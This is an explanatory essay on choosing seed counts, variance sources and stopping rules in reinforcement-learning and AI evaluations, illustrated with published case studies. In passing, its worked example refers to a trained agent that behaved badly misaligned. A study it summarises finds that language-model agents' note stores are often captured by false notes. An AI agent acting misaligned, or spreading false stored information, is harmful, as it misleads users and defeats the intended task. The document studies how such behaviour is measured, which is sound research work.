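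A published variance between seeds usually includes evaluation noise. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports average seed variances of 0.0025 to 0.0043 across four simulated robot environments, equivalent to standard deviations of 5.0 to 6.6 percentage points. If every seed produced an agent that succeeds half the time, testing each agent on 100 independent episodes would still produce a variance of 0.0025. Such figures are hard to interpret without the number of test episodes.

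### When the data matter more than the seed

Some agents learn from a batch of recorded attempts that the researchers collect beforehand. A different batch could produce a different agent, but adding seeds won't show this if every run uses the same batch. *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, the study of agents that operate software, measured the effect by collecting three separate batches for each of three tasks and training eight seeds on each batch. Squaring its reported standard deviations gives the following shares of the variance.

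| Task | Data batch | Training seed | Choice of test screens | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the order is complete | 16% | 8% | 23% | 53% |
| Click the right form field | 21% | 9% | 35% | 35% |
| Click a search filter | 48% | 10% | 7% | 34% |

Repeating the test on the same screens gave identical results, so none of the variation came from rerunning it. The choice of screens did affect the results, and on the form-field task it mattered more than the data batch. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variation on any task. These findings don't contradict Reveron-Fonseca's breakdown, because each agent in that gridworld generated its own experience during training, so there was no equivalent of the data batch.

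On the search-filter task, the standard deviations were 26 points for the data batch, 12 for the seed and 22 for the remainder. Ignoring variation from the choice of test screens, the average of five runs on one batch has a standard error of 28 points. Ten runs on the same batch would reduce it only to 27, while five runs, each on a different batch, would reduce it to 16. In the paper's results, five seeds trained on one set of data averaged 53% on this task, while the later grid of 24 runs averaged 29%. The paper attributes the difference to the data.

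Each new batch has to be collected independently. When the researchers resampled one batch instead, the measured standard deviation on the hardest task fell by half, from 0.36 to 0.18. Resampling also missed the worst failures. None of the 24 resampled runs scored below 10%, compared with three of the ten runs on independent data.

These shares are uncertain. Three batches give as rough an estimate of a standard deviation as three seeds do, so the 48% could be far off. The remainder also mixes two sources of variation, because only one agent was trained for each combination of seed and batch. One is run-to-run nondeterminism, meaning variation that persists when the seed and data are fixed, which is how the paper describes the whole remainder. The other is any tendency for particular seeds to suit particular batches. Training some combinations twice would separate the two. One configuration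 was trained twice and scored 5% and then 86%, which is some direct evidence of nondeterminism.

### Why the same seed can give a different agent

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Graphics processors split a sum among many small units, and the order in which the units finish can vary. In reinforcement learning, the resulting tiny error can eventually lead the agent to choose a different action, and the differences in experience then compound.

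Nagarajan and colleagues measured the effects of individual sources of randomness on deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm, in Breakout. They trained agents in groups of five, letting at most one source vary in each group. With everything fixed, all five agents finished with exactly the same score. When only the graphics processor's arithmetic could vary, the standard deviation of the final scores was 12% of their average. It was 17% when only the exploratory actions varied and 44% when only the initial weights did. These percentages are rough because each group had only five agents, but the arithmetic clearly had more than a slight effect.

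Image classifiers also vary between runs with the same seed. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, found a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.020 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different seeds. They describe the fixed-seed variation as nearly 74% of the standard deviation, but because variances add, the share is better expressed as 55% of the variance.

By the early 2020s, reinforcement-learning researchers treated hardware as a standard source of variation. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside initial weights, training seeds and randomness during the test, and cites *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, 2021).

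Variation between runs with the same seed is avoidable, at least in small experiments. Reveron-Fonseca retrained six agents from their original seeds on a laptop CPU, and all six had weights bit-for-bit identical to the originals. Nagarajan and colleagues got the same result on a GPU by switching on deterministic arithmetic and giving each source of randomness its own seed. But when they ran that program on two machines with different GPUs and software versions, each machine reproduced its own results but not the other's.

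Some published "seeds" are only labels for repeat runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested each language model three times and labelled the runs 42, 2024 and 2025. The models always chose their most likely output, so the seed had no effect. The scores still varied, partly because companies that run models for customers process requests in batches and don't guarantee identical output. This spread comes from retesting the same model, so it doesn't show how much scores would vary if the model were retrained.

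Nondeterminism doesn't invalidate the formula for the expected shift, because the spread between independent runs already includes it. A change of machine or software between the two batches is more worrying, because it could shift every new run in the same direction, and more seeds would not average that out. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one model's accuracy on a 30-question test differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Much of that difference could be chance. If single tests have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest and lowest of five averages of ten tests each would typically differ by about 7 points.

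Retraining one of the original seeds before starting on the new ones is a useful precaution that takes little compute. If the program is deterministic and the new weights match the original ones, the code, settings and machine have not changed in any way that affects training. If the weights don't match, replaying the original saved agents will at least show whether the test has changed.

### Choosing what to add

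The breakdown of the variation has to be measured on the evaluation being run, because it varies widely between tasks. Tomilin and colleagues found that ten seeds gave intervals of about ±5% of the average score on two of their robot tasks and about ±30% on three others. Reveron-Fonseca suggests a short pilot with replays. The pilot should work well for evaluation noise, which it estimates from many episodes, but less well for seed variance. Even with 30 seeds, the interval for the memory-free agents' seed variance was 0.0012 to 0.0053, more than a fourfold range.

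Verma argues that one seed can be enough if the results vary little between prompts and between settings, and gives an example with a bound of ±2 points. This seems reasonable for measurements such as training speed. Verma rightly does not extend this to small gains from training or to claims that a method is stable, because a run can be steady and still differ from the next one.

Alignment rates can have one more source of noise. If a language model judges whether the agent behaved as intended, it may give a different verdict on the same episode the next time. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures the stability of language models' reasoning, acknowledges that some of the noise it attributes to the models may come from its judge. Judging saved transcripts a second time would show how often the verdicts change, without running the agent again.

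The table below matches each source of variation to its remedy. The choice of remedy depends on how large the terms of the formula are after division by the numbers of seeds, maps and repeats, and on the resources each remedy requires.

| Largest part | How to recognise it | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Agents differ, and keep their scores when replayed | Seeds |
| Evaluation noise | The same agent's score changes when replayed | Episodes with the saved agents |
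| Test map, for claims about maps in general | Every agent fails on the same maps | Maps |
| Seed-by-map | Different agents fail on different maps | Maps, which are cheaper than seeds and help equally with this part |
| Data batch | Agents trained on the same batch score alike | Data draws, each with a new seed |
| Nondeterminism | The same seed and data give different agents | Runs, whether or not the seed is new |
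| Judge | The verdict on a saved episode changes | Repeat judgements, or a clearer criterion |

The table can mislead when the first runs miss a rare kind of agent. In the worked example, the test episodes explain at most 14% of the variance between the first five success rates, so the researcher should add seeds. But the first five alignment rates had a variance of only 0.00017, and the episodes could explain 0.00012 of it, or 70%. On that evidence, the researcher should test the same five agents for longer. That would have given a very precise alignment rate of about 99%, but the researcher would never have trained run 7, which was badly misaligned.

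## Choosing the number of seeds and the stopping rule in advance

If more seeds are needed, it is safest to decide how many to train and when to stop before the new runs begin. Otherwise, a researcher who dislikes the result of ten runs can train two more in the hope of a better one.

### How many seeds a difference requires

The standard calculation, called a power calculation, starts from the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect, d, and the standard deviation between runs, s. For a comparison of two groups with n runs in each:

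n = 2(z_α + z_β)² s² / d²

The value z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. To be significant, the gap between the two averages must exceed 1.96 times its standard deviation, s√(2/n). For the gap to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference d must be 0.84 standard deviations above it. So d must equal 2.80 × s√(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula.

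Verma applies it to language-model training, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the seeds needed. Verma concludes that most small gains reported from one or three seeds would fail this test. A 5-point gain is described as defensible with three seeds in one of the book's captions, but this looks like a slip, because the table beside it lists 16. With three runs per method, a t-test would detect a 5-point gain only about 16% of the time.

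The formula uses the normal distribution instead of the wider t distribution, so it slightly underestimates the number of seeds needed when groups are small. Detecting the 5-point gain actually takes 17 seeds. Krishnamachari suggests a simpler rule: ten seeds as a practical minimum and 30 as a comfortable number. With Verma's standard deviation, ten seeds per method can reliably detect a gap of about 7 points, and 30 can detect about 4. Doubling the standard deviation doubles those gaps.

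When seeds are added to a finished evaluation, the size of the first batch is fixed, which limits how small a change the new runs can detect. With the worked example's standard deviation of 9.6 points, the first average is so uncertain that even an unlimited number of new runs could reliably detect only a change of 12 points or more. With five new runs, the change would have to be about 19 points. Detecting a real fall of 6 points would have taken about 41 runs in each batch, so doubling a five-seed evaluation is a poor way to find out whether something has changed.

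Adding seeds is better suited to estimating a single rate than to detecting a difference. For a single rate, the researcher can choose a target width for the confidence interval. With the same standard deviation, an interval of ±5 points takes about 17 runs in total, 12 more than the original five.

Reducing s also lowers the number of seeds needed, and the reduction can be large because n depends on s². Verma found that training with 4-bit numbers gave a standard deviation about a third of that with 16-bit numbers, which cut the seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about seven. This only helps someone willing to use the 4-bit method, since changing the number format changes the training itself.

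### The standard deviation is a guess too

Colas and colleagues introduced this kind of calculation to deep reinforcement learning in 2018. They recommend a pilot study to estimate the standard deviations, then a power calculation, then the full experiment. Their example compares two versions of an algorithm on a simulated running task. Five pilot runs of each version gave average scores of 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). They calculated that five runs of each version had a 49% chance of detecting a gap of that size, and that ten would have an 81% chance. With ten runs of each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

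The example sets d to the gap observed in the pilot. This is risky because the gap may shrink through regression towards the mean, and the calculated number of seeds would then be too small. A safer choice for d is the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

Colas and colleagues warn mainly about s, the standard deviation estimated from pilot runs. With five runs, s is about 6% too low on average, and it is not unusual for it to be 40% too low. An error that large would lead a researcher to plan seven runs per method when 17 are needed. Colas and colleagues therefore advise doing at least 20 pilot runs and using more seeds in the main experiment than the calculation gives.

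Most small evaluations include fewer than twenty training runs in total, let alone twenty pilot runs. A precaution that requires fewer pilot runs is to plan with a deliberately high value of s. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, multiplying a five-run estimate by 1.56 gives a value that exceeds the true standard deviation about 80% of the time. In the worked example, this raises the number of runs needed to detect a 10-point difference from about 15 per batch to about 35.

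No such multiplier corrects the estimate for the alignment rate. Applied to the first five runs, the formula would give only about two runs per batch for detecting a 5-point change, because none of those runs produced an agent like run 7's.

### Sharing seeds between methods

A researcher who compares two methods can train both on the same seeds and analyse the difference within each seed. Krishnamachari recommends this kind of pairing, because anything that makes a seed easy or hard for both methods cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores on the same seed, the number of seeds required becomes:

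n = 2(1 − ρ)(z_α + z_β)² s² / d²

A correlation of 0.5 between paired results halves the number of seeds needed, so Verma's 44 seeds per method would become 22. A correlation of zero leaves the number unchanged, and a negative correlation increases it.

Pairing works when the seed controls something that affects both methods in the same way, such as the layout of the training mazes. It is less likely to work when the seed only initializes the random-number generator, because two runs with the same seed can then have almost nothing else in common. Methods with different networks turn the same random numbers into different starting weights, and their agents' experience diverges once they choose different actions.

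With few seeds, pairing can also widen the confidence interval. A paired test on five seeds has a t multiplier of 2.78, compared with 2.31 for two separate groups of five, so the correlation between paired results has to exceed about 0.3 before the paired interval is narrower. Five pairs are too few to establish whether it does. With a sample correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the true value is −0.68 to 0.96. It makes sense to choose the paired analysis in advance, based on what the seeds control, and to keep to it.

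Pairing can't help compare a first batch with a new one, because the two batches have different seeds by definition. When researchers expand a paired comparison between two methods, they have to run every new seed on both.

### Why "add seeds until it is significant" misleads

Suppose a researcher compares two equally good methods with n seeds each and tests the gap at the 5% level. If the gap is significant, the researcher stops and reports it. If not, the researcher doubles the seeds and tests all 2n seeds per method together, again at 5%.

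The first test gives a false positive 5% of the time. The second would too on its own, but half of its data comes from the first test, so both sometimes give a false positive in the same experiment. If the averages are normally distributed, this happens in about 1.7% of experiments. The chance that at least one test is significant is therefore 5 + 5 − 1.7, or about 8.3%. Five equally spaced tests raise the rate to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. With no limit on the number of seeds, a researcher who kept adding seeds and testing would eventually find a significant difference between two identical methods.

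The same thing happens without a formal test. If an evaluation requires a success rate of at least 80% and a method's true rate is exactly 80%, one batch of seeds passes half the time. If the researcher doubles the seeds whenever the first batch fails and accepts the pooled result, the chance of passing rises to 62.5%.

Stopping early also exaggerates the effect. With five seeds per method and a standard deviation of 9.6 points, a gap has to be at least 14 points to be significant. If the real gap is 5 points, every experiment that stops at the first test with a significant result in favour of the better method will report a gap at least 2.8 times the real one.

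Adding seeds is still reasonable, because the extra runs are good data. The bias comes from using the result to decide whether to collect them.

### Fixed totals and two-look thresholds

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of seeds in advance, train with all of them and test once. A researcher can start with five seeds to check that the code works, as long as the experiment continues to the planned ten regardless of the first five results.

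Researchers who want the option of stopping early can use the stricter thresholds that statisticians developed for clinical trials. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at each look. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts with a very strict threshold and ends with one close to the usual one. The following table gives the thresholds for two looks and the gap that each would require in the worked example's units, using a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

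| Rule | p-value needed with 5 seeds per method | p-value needed with 10 seeds per method | Gap needed, in points | False positives overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two uncorrected tests | 0.05 | 0.05 | 14, then 9 | 8.3% |
| Fixed total of ten | no test | 0.05 | 9 | 5% |
| Pocock | 0.0294 | 0.0294 | 16, then 10 | 5% |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 0.0052 | 0.0480 | 23, then 9 | 5% |

For small evaluations, O'Brien-Fleming seems the better choice. It loses almost no statistical power at the final test, and it stops early only when the gap is so large that more seeds would be unlikely to reverse it. Pocock stops early more often, which helps when each run is very expensive. Both methods' thresholds assume that averages follow a bell curve, so they are only approximate with five runs. They also don't correct the exaggerated gaps in evaluations that stop early.

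The researcher has to choose the thresholds before the first look. Suppose someone has already tested five seeds at the 5% level and would have stopped if the result had been significant. If they now add seeds and test the pooled data, the overall false-positive rate will exceed 5%, whatever threshold they use. But they can still state a hypothesis, train a new batch and test that batch alone at the 5% level. The new runs are independent of the old result, so this test is valid whatever the reason for adding them. The first batch is left out of the test but still contributes to the estimate of the rate.

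### Testing in rounds with AdaStop

In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) extended repeated checking of results during an experiment to scores that are not bell-shaped. They surveyed the reinforcement-learning papers at a major 2022 conference and found 18 that used a popular set of simulated robot tasks. Eleven of these used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten.

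For two methods, AdaStop works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses the number of runs per round, N, the maximum number of rounds, K, and the overall false-positive rate, α.
2. In each round, the researcher trains N new agents with each method and gives every agent one score.
3. The program adds up each method's scores from all the rounds so far and takes the gap between the two totals.
4. It then shuffles the method labels within each round, up to 10,000 times, and recalculates the gap each time. If the methods are really the same, the labels are arbitrary and the real gap should look like the shuffled ones.
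5. It sets a threshold so that only a share α/K of the shuffles cross it for the first time in this round.
6. If the real gap exceeds the threshold, the program reports a difference and stops. Otherwise the researcher runs another round, up to the maximum of K.

With five runs per method, the ten scores can be divided into two groups of five in 126 distinct ways. In a two-round design with α at 5%, the experiment stops after the first round only if the real division is among the three most extreme. With two runs per method, only three divisions are possible, so the experiment can never stop after the first round.

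When there are more than two methods, the program first tests the pair with the largest gap. If that gap exceeds the threshold, the program removes the pair and recalculates the threshold for the remaining pairs. This keeps the chance of any false positive across all comparisons at or below α.

Mathieu and colleagues tried different AdaStop designs on recorded scores from two robot-control algorithms. With up to five rounds of four runs, AdaStop detected the difference 82% of the time and used about 12 runs per method on average. Standard tests with a fixed sample needed 15 runs to detect it 80% of the time. With up to two rounds of five runs, which matches doubling a five-seed evaluation, AdaStop detected the difference only 47% of the time. Mathieu and colleagues advise planning for a maximum of at least 30 runs per method. A design with up to six rounds of five runs meets that recommendation,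 and it detected the difference 88% of the time using 14.5 runs on average.

Mathieu and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate stays below α at any sample size if the two methods have identical score distributions. But most researchers want to compare averages, and two methods can have the same average with very different distributions. For averages, the proof holds only as the number of runs per round grows large. In a simulation with five rounds of five runs, they compared a method with steady scores to one with the same average whose scores fell into two equal clusters. The false-positive rate was 9.5% instead of 5%. It reached about 20% when 90% of the second method's runs fell in one cluster and 10% fell far away.

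That last case resembles an alignment rate with occasional bad agents, so AdaStop is less trustworthy for alignment than for ordinary success rates. It also compares methods on only one task at a time, and it doesn't help estimate a single method's rate precisely. When the rounds run out, the program treats the methods as equal, but this only means that it found no difference. Showing that two methods are close enough to count as equal requires an equivalence margin.

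### A lead that ten more seeds removed

*Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) shows what rules written in advance can do. The study used simulated evolution instead of reinforcement learning. Foraging agents with brains based on the wiring diagram (connectome) of an adult fruit fly evolved for 600 generations alongside agents with randomised wiring. The original experiment had ten seeds in each of four environments.

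Two of the control groups had randomised wiring throughout. The other two kept the fly's connections from the senses and to the motor neurons, and randomised only the interior. In an environment with safe food and no pursuing predator, one of the controls with only a randomised interior finished 0.264 fitness units ahead of the connectome (p = 0.029 after correction for four comparisons). Park then wrote down three rules, including one for deciding whether this lead had replicated, before running seeds 10 to 19 in two of the environments with the same program and settings.

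The table gives each control's median lead over the connectome in the safe environment. A negative number means that the connectome was ahead.

| Control | Seeds 0 to 9 | Seeds 10 to 19 | All 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wiring, shuffled | 0.621 | 0.304 | 0.491 |
| All wiring, swapped in pairs | 0.403 | −0.100 | 0.214 |
| Interior only, shuffled | 0.264 | −0.031 | 0.104 |
| Interior only, swapped in pairs | 0.064 | −0.090 | 0.011 |

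The interior shuffle's lead disappeared in the new seeds. The 90% interval ran from a lead of 0.068 for the control to a lead of 0.152 for the connectome, which is inconsistent with anything close to the original 0.264. The lead of the second control in the table also disappeared, while that of the first halved but remained clear. If Park had reported only the pooled figures, the two leads that disappeared would have seemed only to shrink.

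All four controls did worse against the connectome in the new seeds than in the first ten. The four drops are linked because Park compared every control with the same connectome runs. If those runs were unlucky in the first ten seeds, every control would have looked too good at once. The interior shuffle's lead was also the largest that either interior control had in any of the four environments, so some regression to the mean was likely.

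Park also had a reason to stop at 20 seeds. A rough simulation based on the observed differences suggested that confirming equality in the safe environment would take about 100 seeds for one interior control and would probably be impossible for the other. Park ran the simulation after seeing the results, but using it to decide against further testing can't create a false positive.

### A pass that its authors declined to count

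Adding seeds can also make a result pass a threshold it had failed. In *The Unreported Variable*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated how solid-state drives clean up old data. They needed to know whether one measure of a drive's extra copying had stabilized as the simulations grew longer. The rule they wrote before the runs required the average to change by less than 5% at the last doubling of simulation length, and the spread between seeds to be below 10% of the average.

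With the three seeds Zhao and colleagues had planned, the average changed by 5.5%, which did not meet the rule. They later used five seeds, to match the rest of the paper, and the change fell to 3.1%. They report that this result meets the rule, but they don't count it as a preregistered pass because they added the seeds after fixing the rule.

This was the right decision, even though they had a reasonable motive for the extra seeds. But the data could not settle the question. If the averages at the two lengths are independent, the published spreads imply a standard error of about 3 percentage points for the five-seed change, so neither 3.1% nor 5.5% is clearly above or below 5%. A better rule would have required the whole confidence interval to lie below the 5% limit. Writing a rule in advance stops a researcher from changing the limit later, but it doesn't ensure that the experiment is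 large enough to tell whether the result is above or below it.

### Preregistration for small experiments

Preregistration means recording the plan for a study before collecting the data, often with an outside registry. This can seem excessive for a small gridworld evaluation. If an agent trains in five minutes, the plan may take longer to write than the experiment takes to run. Much small-scale work is also exploratory, and a researcher who is still learning what to measure can't sensibly commit to a measure.

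These are good objections to a formal registry, but researchers can record their plans in a much simpler way. Zhao and colleagues wrote their rules in comments at the top of their test scripts and published the scripts, so that readers could compare the rules with the version of the code that produced each result. Park kept a dated research log. Krishnamachari asks only that researchers write down the hypothesis, the main measure and the test conditions before the runs, and then report every condition, including those where the method doesn't help. Exploratory runs need no plan as long as the paper calls them exploratory.

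A note in the researcher's own files is weaker evidence than an outside registration, because nobody else can confirm that the researcher hadn't already looked at the results. It still protects against forgetting or quietly revising the original plan, which is probably the more common problem. Writing the plan down doesn't protect against bugs. Park's first preregistered experiment contained an error that made every agent drift to one side, and the connectome's early advantage disappeared after Park fixed the error.

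For the worked example, a sufficient plan would fit in a few lines:

- **Purpose:** to estimate both rates more precisely, and to check whether the first batch was typical.
- **Runs:** five new agents, from seeds 6 to 10, with the same code and test episodes.
- **Measures:** success rate and alignment rate per episode, with the definitions used for the first batch.
- **Failures:** if a run crashes, restart it with the same seed before looking at any scores. Keep every run that finishes, however badly it scores.
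- **Report:** the first batch, the new batch and the pooled result, with the score of every run.
- **Stopping:** no more seeds after seed 10 under this plan. If one agent behaves very differently from the rest, investigate it and write a new plan before training others.

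## What happened when researchers added seeds

Several teams have added seeds to their own experiments. Some found that the extra runs changed a conclusion, others found that a result held, and one ran 20 seeds to measure how quickly its confidence intervals narrowed. Of the seven studies below, three use reinforcement learning, a fourth combines it with imitation learning, and the other three come from neighbouring areas where researchers also have to average over a few random runs.

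### Results that changed

MountainCar is a standard reinforcement-learning problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent loses one point per step and an attempt ends after 200 steps, so an agent that never gets out scores −200. One program that Li and colleagues found through automated search averaged −178.6 over three seeds, and −144.9 when they evaluated it again with ten seeds. The standard algorithm scored −200 on all ten seeds.

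The average changed so much because each agent either solved the task or failed outright. Eight of the ten agents got out of the valley, with scores from −121 to −154, and two never did. In the earlier batch, two of the three had failed. If each run has a 20% chance of failing, three runs will include at least two failures about 10% of the time, so the first batch was unlucky but not extremely unusual. The share of runs that solved the task, one in three and then eight in ten, describes these results better than the average score does.

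The ten runs replaced the first three. Two failures and an average of −178.6 imply that the third run scored about −135.8, and that score does not appear among the ten. With all thirteen runs counted, the success rate is 69% (nine successes) instead of 80%. Li and colleagues had a good reason to run more seeds, and they also ran ten for the standard algorithm. But setting aside a first batch after seeing a low score tends to raise the reported rate. Here it hardly affects the conclusion, since nine successes in thirteen is still far better than the standard algorithm's none in ten.

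The ten seeds include the study's three standard ones, one of which failed. If the first batch used the same three, as the study's protocol specifies, at least one seed that failed in that batch succeeded when retrained.

Li and colleagues added seeds only for MountainCar, although some of their robot tasks look just as all-or-nothing. On a peg-insertion task, the standard algorithm earned a high score with one of three seeds, and the new program did so with two. Most of the 167% gain they report comes from that one extra success.

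*Teach it to stop, not just to click*, which mixes reinforcement learning with imitation, first reported a result that was too pessimistic. The agent had to click a search filter that it wrongly treated as already on. In an earlier draft, the researchers concluded that training could not fix this fault because the agent made 0 correct clicks out of 14. They withdrew the claim when five seeds gave success rates from 0% to 86%. They now also regard two other early results, each 0 out of 5, as inconclusive, which is reasonable because 0 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%.

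The researchers withdrew a second claim about how much training data the agent needs. In a single run, the success rate had risen from 47% to 82% as the number of training examples increased from 4 to 16. When they repeated the experiment with three data seeds, the average success rate fell from 44% to 25% and then rose to 40%, with no clear trend.

The added seeds may not fully explain the change in the click result, because the test screens also changed between drafts. The researchers explain the score of 0 out of 14 as a low draw from a very wide distribution. This fits the new test screens, where one of the five agents scored zero, better than the screens used for training. On the training screens, the five-seed average was 36% with a standard deviation of only 10 points, so a score of zero would be surprising.

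Five seeds were enough to overturn the claim but not to show how the scores were distributed. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores departs from having a single peak, gave a p-value of 0.38 with five runs and 0.07 with ten. The second value misses the usual 5% threshold, but the ten runs look like two clusters, with about 40% of runs near a success rate of 9% and 60% near 80%. This training therefore seldom produces an agent with a success rate near the average of about 50%.

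The largest expansion, from three seeds to 44 per model, was in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which did not involve reinforcement learning. It studied language-model agents that answer questions from a store of notes, write their answers back into it and never delete anything. When a store starts with many false notes, usually either the false notes take over almost completely, which the researchers call capture, or accurate notes come to outnumber them. With three seeds for each of five models, 7 of 15 runs (47%) ended in capture. With 44 seeds, 173 of 220 (79%) did.

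The five models tended to have the same outcome on any given seed. Chen and colleagues calculate that this makes the variance of the pooled rate 3.75 times what it would be for independent runs. The 15 runs were therefore equivalent to only about four independent runs, which would give a standard error of about 20 points, so a 32-point shift is not remarkable. The first three seeds did not reveal the problem. The estimated share of variance due to seeds was 2% with those three and 69% with nine.

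Adding seeds weakened one predictor of which models are most prone to capture and strengthened another. The first ranked the models by how often they copied false notes early in a run. Its rank correlation with the capture rate, where 1 means perfect agreement, fell from 0.98 with three seeds to between 0.31 and 0.80 with 44. The second used each model's copying rate at different shares of false notes, and its correlation rose from 0.82 to 1.00. With only five models, a few changes in their order can move the correlation a lot.

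A result can also disappear because the effect was small. In *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained language models by ordinary next-word prediction and compared two orderings of the same layers, which used four mechanisms for combining information across a text. With two seeds per ordering, the results were clearly separated. The effect disappeared with four seeds and was still absent with eight, when the difference in prediction error was 0.16%.

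With two runs per method, clean separation between the scores is weak evidence that the methods differ. There are six ways to divide four scores into a first pair and a second pair, and in two of them both scores in one pair are higher than both in the other. Two identical methods would therefore look cleanly separated a third of the time. With four seeds per method, the chance falls to about 3%, and with eight it is about 1 in 6,400.

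Before the final seeds ran, Kim and colleagues set a rule that a difference counts as real only if it exceeds twice the standard deviation between runs. The rule becomes stricter with more seeds, because the averages become more precise while the threshold stays about the same. The difference between two identical methods would exceed the threshold about 18% of the time with two seeds, 3% with four and 0.1% with eight.

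Two other effects passed the rule at eight seeds. Confining each mechanism to one block of neighbouring layers raised the error by 0.59%, and using a single mechanism throughout raised it by 1.68%. The 95% interval for the effect of layer order runs from −0.10% to +0.42%, so the data support a slightly weaker claim than Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the exact order of well-mixed layers does not matter.

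### Results that held

*MLToolBench* uses reinforcement learning to train language-model agents to diagnose problems in machine-learning code. It mainly compares rewarding only the final result with also rewarding individual tool calls that seem useful. In the main experiment, agents trained with the extra reward had a 69.2% success rate on tasks similar to those in training, compared with 48.0% for agents trained without it. Over three seeds, the averages were 68.7% and 47.9%.

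The main run is probably one of the three. If so, the other two runs with the extra reward averaged about 68.5%. Either way, the gap stayed at about 21 points, though the researchers repeated only the last stage of training.

The gap on less familiar tasks also looks stable, at 4 points in the main run and 5 over three seeds, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The test had ten such tasks with ten attempts at each. If the attempts were independent, one agent's score would have a standard error of about 5 points, which is about as large as the gap.

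A much smaller lead held up in a study of robot controllers that learned from human demonstrations instead of rewards. In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They trained 63 configurations with one seed each. Two of the best, EffVLA and OFT, were 0.8 points apart, so the researchers trained both with four more seeds.

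| | Original run | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EffVLA success rate | 79.8% | 77.2% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| OFT success rate | 79.0% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| EffVLA's lead, in points | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

EffVLA outperformed OFT every time. Across the four new seeds, EffVLA averaged 78.8%, 1.0 point below its original run, and OFT averaged 77.6%, 1.4 points below its original run. The first seed had favored both controllers, so comparing them on the same seed removed most of the effect of luck.

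With the results paired by seed, the 95% interval for EffVLA's lead is 0.5 to 1.7 points. Treating the same ten scores as two unrelated groups gives an interval from −0.9 to 3.1, which includes zero and so would not show which controller is better. Pairing narrows the interval this much because the two controllers' scores have a correlation of 0.98.

That correlation is surprisingly high. Each score comes from about 1,000 attempts and has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the two controllers' tests were independent, the lead should vary by about 1.8 points from seed to seed, but it varied by only 0.5. The controllers probably faced the same test conditions and mostly succeeded or failed on the same ones. If those conditions were also the same for all five seeds, the lead is reliable for that test but less certain under new conditions. The other 61 configurations still have one seed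 each, and Sun and colleagues treat gaps of less than a point between them as unresolved.

### How much the extra seeds improved precision

In Tomilin and colleagues' 20-seed experiment on safe reinforcement learning, half the width of the 95% interval averaged about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The worst case with two seeds was ±382%, on a task in which a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping two feet off the ground. With three seeds, the intervals around different methods' training curves overlapped for most of training, so three seeds were not enough to rank the methods.

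Tomilin and colleagues describe the gains beyond five seeds as small, and they use ten for most of their experiments. This seems sensible for a typical task, but five seeds would be too few for the hardest tasks. Some of those still had intervals of about ±30% with 20 seeds, because an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful.

Intervals were wider with 20 seeds than with three on two tasks, reaching for a target with a robot arm and pushing a block. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the first three runs agreeing by chance. For the interval to widen between three seeds and 20, the estimated standard deviation has to rise more than fivefold. If scores were normally distributed, this would happen only 3% or 4% of the time for a single measure. Each published width averages 16 measures (reward and safety cost for each of eight methods), so widening by chance should be rarer still.

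Occasional failed runs seem a more likely explanation than ordinary scatter, since a batch of three runs will often include none. Average costs close to zero could also inflate widths expressed as percentages. The published widths combine reward and cost, so they can't be used to tell whether safety takes more seeds to measure than performance.

### What separated the results that held from those that changed

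The size of the gap relative to the spread between seeds explains much of the difference. The following table divides each gap by the standard deviation between runs of the same method. It leaves out *MLToolBench*, where the gap was about 21 points and the averages changed by half a point at most.

| Comparison | Seeds per method | Gap ÷ standard deviation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of layers (Kim and colleagues) | 8 | 0.65 | Clear with two seeds, gone with four |
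| EffVLA and OFT (Sun and colleagues) | 5 | 0.8 | Same controller ahead on every seed |
| Mechanisms confined to blocks (Kim and colleagues) | 8 | 2.5 | Clear with eight seeds |
| One mechanism throughout (Kim and colleagues) | 8 | 6 | Clear with eight seeds |

Reliably detecting a gap of 0.65 standard deviations would take about 38 seeds per method, so a comparison with two seeds could have detected it only by luck. The gap between the robot controllers is almost as small and would normally take about 25 seeds to detect. Five were enough because the researchers compared the controllers within each seed, and the average lead was 2.4 times the standard deviation of the five differences.

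Pairing also protected some of the conclusions in the memory study. Chen and colleagues tested four ways of keeping false notes from taking over, at first with three seeds. When they expanded to 44 seeds, the baseline capture rate, measured without any protection, moved by up to 68 points. Their verdicts on the four methods still held, although they downgraded one result as underpowered. Sharing seeds multiplied the variance of the overall capture rates by about 3.6, but that of comparisons within a seed by only 1.1 to 1.5.

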